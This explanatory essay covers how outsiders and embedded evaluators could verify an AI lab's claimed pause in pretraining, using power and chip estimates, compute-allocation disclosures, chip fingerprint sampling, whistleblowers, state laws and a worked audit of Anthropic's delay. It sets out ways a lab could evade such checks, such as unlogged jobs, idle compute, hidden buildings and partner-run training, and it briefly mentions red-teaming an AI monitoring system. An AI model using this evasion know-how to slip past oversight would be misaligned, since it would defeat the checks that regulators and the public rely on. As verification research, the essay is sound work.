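A journalist can test a customer ban by trying to open an account from a barred country. If the attempt works, the ban isn't fully enforced, but even if it fails, other people may still be getting in, as the operators of the 24,000 fraudulent Claude accounts did. Testers can check a blocked capability more thoroughly because they can send the public model as many requests as they like. However, they can't see whether the lab's staff use a version without the block.

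The measures that slow a lab's research directly are the hardest to see from outside.

### Satellites, chips and company accounts

Outsiders can estimate how much computing a lab could do. Epoch AI, for example, estimates the power capacity of large data centers from satellite images and building permits. The chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building limits how much power they can use. If a site can supply 200 megawatts and each chip needs two kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site can run about 100,000 chips. Thermal images can show roughly whether the cooling is under heavy load.

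Chip purchases provide another estimate. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies have the computing power to develop frontier models, so observers have few buyers to watch. But labs also rent chips from cloud companies. Anthropic uses several suppliers, and an observer may not know which building would host its next training run.

Company accounts help a little. Anthropic is a listed company, so it has to publish regular financial reports. Companies usually record the cost of serving customers separately from the cost of research, so a large, lasting shift of compute from one to the other might show up in the reports, though a six-week delay probably wouldn't. If the chips reserved for pretraining run experiments instead, their cost is still recorded under research.

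These methods would work best for a lab that canceled a data center or left one dark.

### Why training and serving customers look alike

A busy data center uses a lot of power whether its chips are training a model or answering customers. In the hypothetical company that Larsen and Dean use to illustrate their compute cap, capabilities research falls from 64% of compute to 19%, but idle compute stays at 7%, so the company's electricity use would hardly change.

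Someone with second-by-second power readings could better tell pretraining from customer use. In pretraining, thousands of chips work in step, so their power use rises and falls together, while customer demand tends to follow the working day. But outsiders rarely have such detailed readings, and data centers can smooth out the swings with batteries, which also protects the grid. A lab can also flatten the daily pattern by running customers' less urgent jobs during quiet hours.

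Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from serving customers. During this stage, a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, producing text and code just as it does for customers. Even an observer who knew that every chip in a building was producing text wouldn't know whether the lab was selling the text or training on it.

### Disclosing where the compute goes

Because outsiders can't infer this split, Larsen and Dean want labs to publish it. They call their system Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures.

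The lab first logs every job on its chips, including the hours used, the user, the type of chip, and the period. Depending on the job, it also records the model, the data, a transcript, and whether the results will be used in training.

The lab then converts the hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. Suppose a lab has 60,000 H100s and 20,000 newer chips, each 2.5 times as powerful. A job that fills all the newer chips uses 25% of the lab's chips but 45% of its computing power. Without the conversion, a lab could make its research look smaller by running it on the best chips.

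Next, AI classifiers and people sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The lab also estimates how much compute was idle, including spare chips, downtime and new equipment not yet in use.

Finally, the lab publishes the percentages and an independent auditor verifies them. The lab also reports how much of the compute for serving customers produced answers that it later trains on, because that compute also improves its models.

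Larsen and Dean think these disclosures would help with almost any form of pacing, not only a cap on research. For example, a lab that promised to use a safer but slower training method could break its promise by using a faster one on compute that nobody was counting.

### Where the figures could be wrong

Many compute jobs are hard to classify. In the example company, safety and other non-capabilities research gets 11% of compute after the shift, and capabilities research gets 19%. If half of the work reported as non-capabilities research was really capabilities research, the true capabilities share would be 24.5%, or 29% more than the company reported.

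The AI Futures Project suggests a way to avoid most of these judgments. A lab would have to publish the code and results of its safety research, with limited exceptions. If it passed off capabilities research as safety research, it would pay for all of the work and share the benefits with its competitors. But researchers might avoid testing safeguards on the lab's real training code for fear of revealing it. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a small amount of published safety research, perhaps 5% of compute, and raise it later if the arrangement worked.

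Labs can also game the rules for counting compute. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn that technical ambiguities create loopholes in laws that depend on compute thresholds. They want standards that reduce gaming without discouraging companies from work that lowers risk. For instance, a rule that counted every safety test as capabilities research would give a lab a reason to run fewer tests.

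A lab could also leave jobs out of the log. If the example company secretly used its idle 7% for research, it would raise its research compute by more than a third. An auditor can look for missing jobs by comparing the log with purchase records, cloud bills and electricity use. Power readings help because idle chips draw much less power than busy ones, though the readings can't show what the busy chips are doing.

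Moving work to another company may be the hardest evasion to catch. A partner could use its own chips to generate training data or run the practice tasks for reinforcement learning, then send the lab the results. The lab's log would be accurate but would omit some of the compute behind its next model. The AI Futures Project proposes that labs agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data. Auditors would then have to check what data enters the lab as well as which jobs run inside it.

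### Evaluators inside the lab

An embedded evaluator could inspect these records directly. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that such evaluators would check that a company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models. He added that although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

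Until recently, outside evaluators often saw a model only when it was finished, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An evaluator who sees only finished models also cannot check whether a lab has postponed the next one.

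Six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses and testing their safeguards. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

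METR's six-member team uses Anthropic's equipment and offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings. But it can require redactions in agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what information belongs in those categories.

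METR may disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic is progressing included a table describing which important evidence METR could and could not discuss after Anthropic's redactions, so readers could at least see how much they had to take on trust.

The same terms could make a pause hard to prove publicly. Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish, and an evaluator would use those records to check a pause. METR might be able to confirm a pause but not publish the evidence. Its confirmation would still be much better than a statement from the company alone, since METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions in November.

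Outside evaluators who get access to a lab may still check it poorly. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said at a conference in October that evaluators need expertise suited to the systems they assess, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. An evaluator who is good at provoking a model into bad behavior may not know how to spot a disguised training run in a job log.

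Evaluators can also become a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. But a group with employee-like access to several labs would know secrets those labs keep from each other, which would make it an attractive target.

### Who pays, and which labs have followed

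Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR, a nonprofit, raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which should make it easier for METR to stay independent of any one lab.

Accenture's position is more awkward because it makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI, which gives it commercial reasons to stay on good terms with AI developers. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. It also acknowledges that independent evaluation has no settled funding system, and that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and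 independence.

Other labs have let evaluators in for specific projects. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. In the test of OpenAI's monitoring that METR published in October, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic earlier in the year.

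Altman promised in September that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators, and the companies that signed the White House accord pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord's wording would allow access much more limited than an employee's. A three-week project can find flaws in a monitoring system, but confirming a pause requires evaluators to stay for as long as the lab could quietly resume the paused work.

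Having the right people inside may not be enough if they have nothing definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing puts "the cart before the horse". She argues that companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control.

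Her objection is stronger for claims about safety than for claims about restraint. If a lab says it will start no training job above a certain size before a certain date, an auditor can check whether it did. But if the lab promises to resume once its safeguards are good enough, the auditor has to judge the safeguards too.

### Proving what a chip was used for

Some researchers want to be able to prove such claims with less reliance on trust. The engineering company Amodo traces the field to a paper published in 2020, a month before GPT-3's release. In it, people from AI companies, universities and think tanks called for using existing techniques from computer security and cryptography to help verify AI development.

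Yonadav Shavit proposed a more specific scheme in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model weights it was working on. The developer would keep a full record of its training, including the data, code and settings. An inspector would pick chips at random, read their fingerprints and ask the developer to match each to a point in the record. The inspector could then repeat a short stretch of the training to see whether it produced the same weights.

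Random checks of a lab's chips are good at catching large secret training runs. If a secret run used 10% of the chips, an inspector who checked 50 at random would have only a 0.5% chance of missing it. If the run used 1% of the chips, the chance of missing it would be about 61%, and the inspector would have to check 459 chips to bring it down to 1%. These figures assume that the inspector knows about all the chips, so a lab could escape the check by hiding a whole building of them.

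According to the United Nations brief, it was possible by 2025, or soon would be, to verify how much compute a developer has and how the developer splits it between training and running models. The brief describes human audits, software records that are hard to falsify, and mechanisms built into hardware.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* sets a higher standard. It argues that a verifier can't rule out secret work just by knowing the total compute used to train a model, or the share of compute that goes to training. The verifier would need evidence identifying each job, and ways to detect hidden ones. The proposal assumes the hardest case, in which two hostile countries with the world's best hackers are checking each other. A lab that wants regulators to believe it could open its records, so it might not need such a demanding system.

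The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* offers a first design and invites readers to find its flaws before anyone tests it in a laboratory. In a discussion under *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, one reply describes inspecting network connections at random, so the operator can't predict which connection the inspector will check or when. The reply also recommends starting with inference (running a finished model) because the methods for checking training are not ready. Until they are, inspectors would audit models after training.

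Inference is easier to check than training because an inspector can rerun one recorded request on the declared model and compare the answers. Each training step depends on the one before and may involve thousands of chips. Tiny rounding differences can build up, so a repeated run may not match the original exactly, even if the lab reported it honestly.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* aims to make several claims provable, including that certain compute is used only for inference, not training. Proof of that would be good evidence against a hidden pretraining run on those chips. It would be weaker evidence of a pause in reinforcement learning, because the lab could save the model's answers and train on them somewhere else. To verify such a pause, an inspector would have to track the answers as well as the chips.

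### Whistleblowers and disclosure laws

Starting a frontier training run takes many people, any of whom could reveal that the lab had made a false claim about it. The AI Futures Project thinks that if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties, whistleblower interviews and protections might be enough to verify how labs use their compute, though the Project would still prefer auditors inside the labs. Interviews don't require anyone to come forward. If an auditor asks every member of the pretraining team whether the run has begun, the lab can hide it only if all of them lie.

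California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees who report a violation of the act or a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Breaking a voluntary pause isn't necessarily either of these. The protection covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may not include an engineer who works on pretraining.

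SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require frameworks too, along with incident reports within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

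None of the three laws requires a lab to pause, announce a pause or tell the public when a training run begins. But a lab could bring a commitment to pause under California's law by writing it into its safety framework. If the lab then broke that commitment, the state could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is very little for a frontier lab, and the lab could also change the framework as long as it published the new version and its reasons. Illinois's auditors might eventually check whether a lab kept such a commitment, if their audits cover whether a developer follows its framework.

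The federal government once came closer to collecting the relevant dates. In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that companies regularly report their large training runs, including planned ones. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal.

Amodei's proposed legislation could create a similar record. In a passage quoted by Lifland, he suggests requiring a risk assessment each time a company begins training a new frontier model or using one internally. If companies had to give a regulator the dates of these assessments, officials could tell when a pause had ended and when a waiting period should start.

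Securities law may deter Anthropic from making false announcements more than any state AI law does. It bars listed companies from misleading investors about important facts, and federal law protects employees who report such fraud. Anthropic's shares rose sharply on the day it announced its delay, so if the announcement were false, investors could plausibly argue that it had mattered to them. Securities law would not stop the company from honestly changing its mind.

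### Confirming Anthropic's six-week delay

To confirm Anthropic's delay, an outsider would need evidence that pretraining had been due to start in November, that it did not start, and that no equivalent run took place under another name.

Evidence of the original date would have to come from before the decision, and might include a schedule, a budget or a reservation of chips. Such evidence would also help answer the suspicion that Anthropic would not have been pretraining in those weeks anyway.

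Anthropic and the auditor would then have to agree on what counts as starting. Labs test a design with smaller runs before committing to the full one, so the auditor might set a limit, such as 1% of the compute planned for the whole model, and look for any job or series of connected jobs that exceeds it.

Suppose Anthropic had reserved 100,000 chips for a 90-day run (the figures here are invented). The run would use 216 million chip-hours, and a six-week delay would free about 101 million of them. The auditor finds that 55 million of the freed hours went to serving customers and 35 million to experiments and reinforcement learning, and that the chips were idle for eight million. The remaining three million hours are missing from the log.

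Even if Anthropic had secretly spent all the missing hours on pretraining, it would have completed only about 1.4% of the run. This is slightly over the limit, so the auditor should ask about them. But the 35 million hours of research deserve more attention, because a large experiment using the new model's design and data could really be the first part of its training.

The auditor could test for this when the official run starts in January. A model trained from scratch begins with random weights. If the first saved copy already performs well, or closely matches the result of a December experiment, Anthropic began earlier than it claimed. The auditor would also have to check chips outside the original reservation and any work by partners.

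The auditor could use interviews and staff records to confirm that Anthropic had moved employees to safety work, but would find it harder to establish whether the company had met its higher standard for alignment and security before resuming. Anthropic would have to show the auditor the standard it had set before seeing the results. Otherwise, it could adjust the standard to match whatever it had achieved by January.

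METR is well placed to make these checks, because it already has a team inside Anthropic and Amodei wants evaluators to verify commitments. It could publish one sentence stating that no pretraining run above the agreed limit began before a particular date, without revealing the model's size or how Anthropic trains it. Anthropic could make that statement more credible by promising in advance not to redact METR's findings.

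Without such a check, the public has little to rely on besides Amodei's statement. The next model's release date will be weak evidence, since a late release could have many causes and faster training could make up for a late start.

The job records would also show how much of the reserved compute went to capabilities experiments during the delay. That matters more than the start date, because those experiments would help Anthropic make up the lost time.
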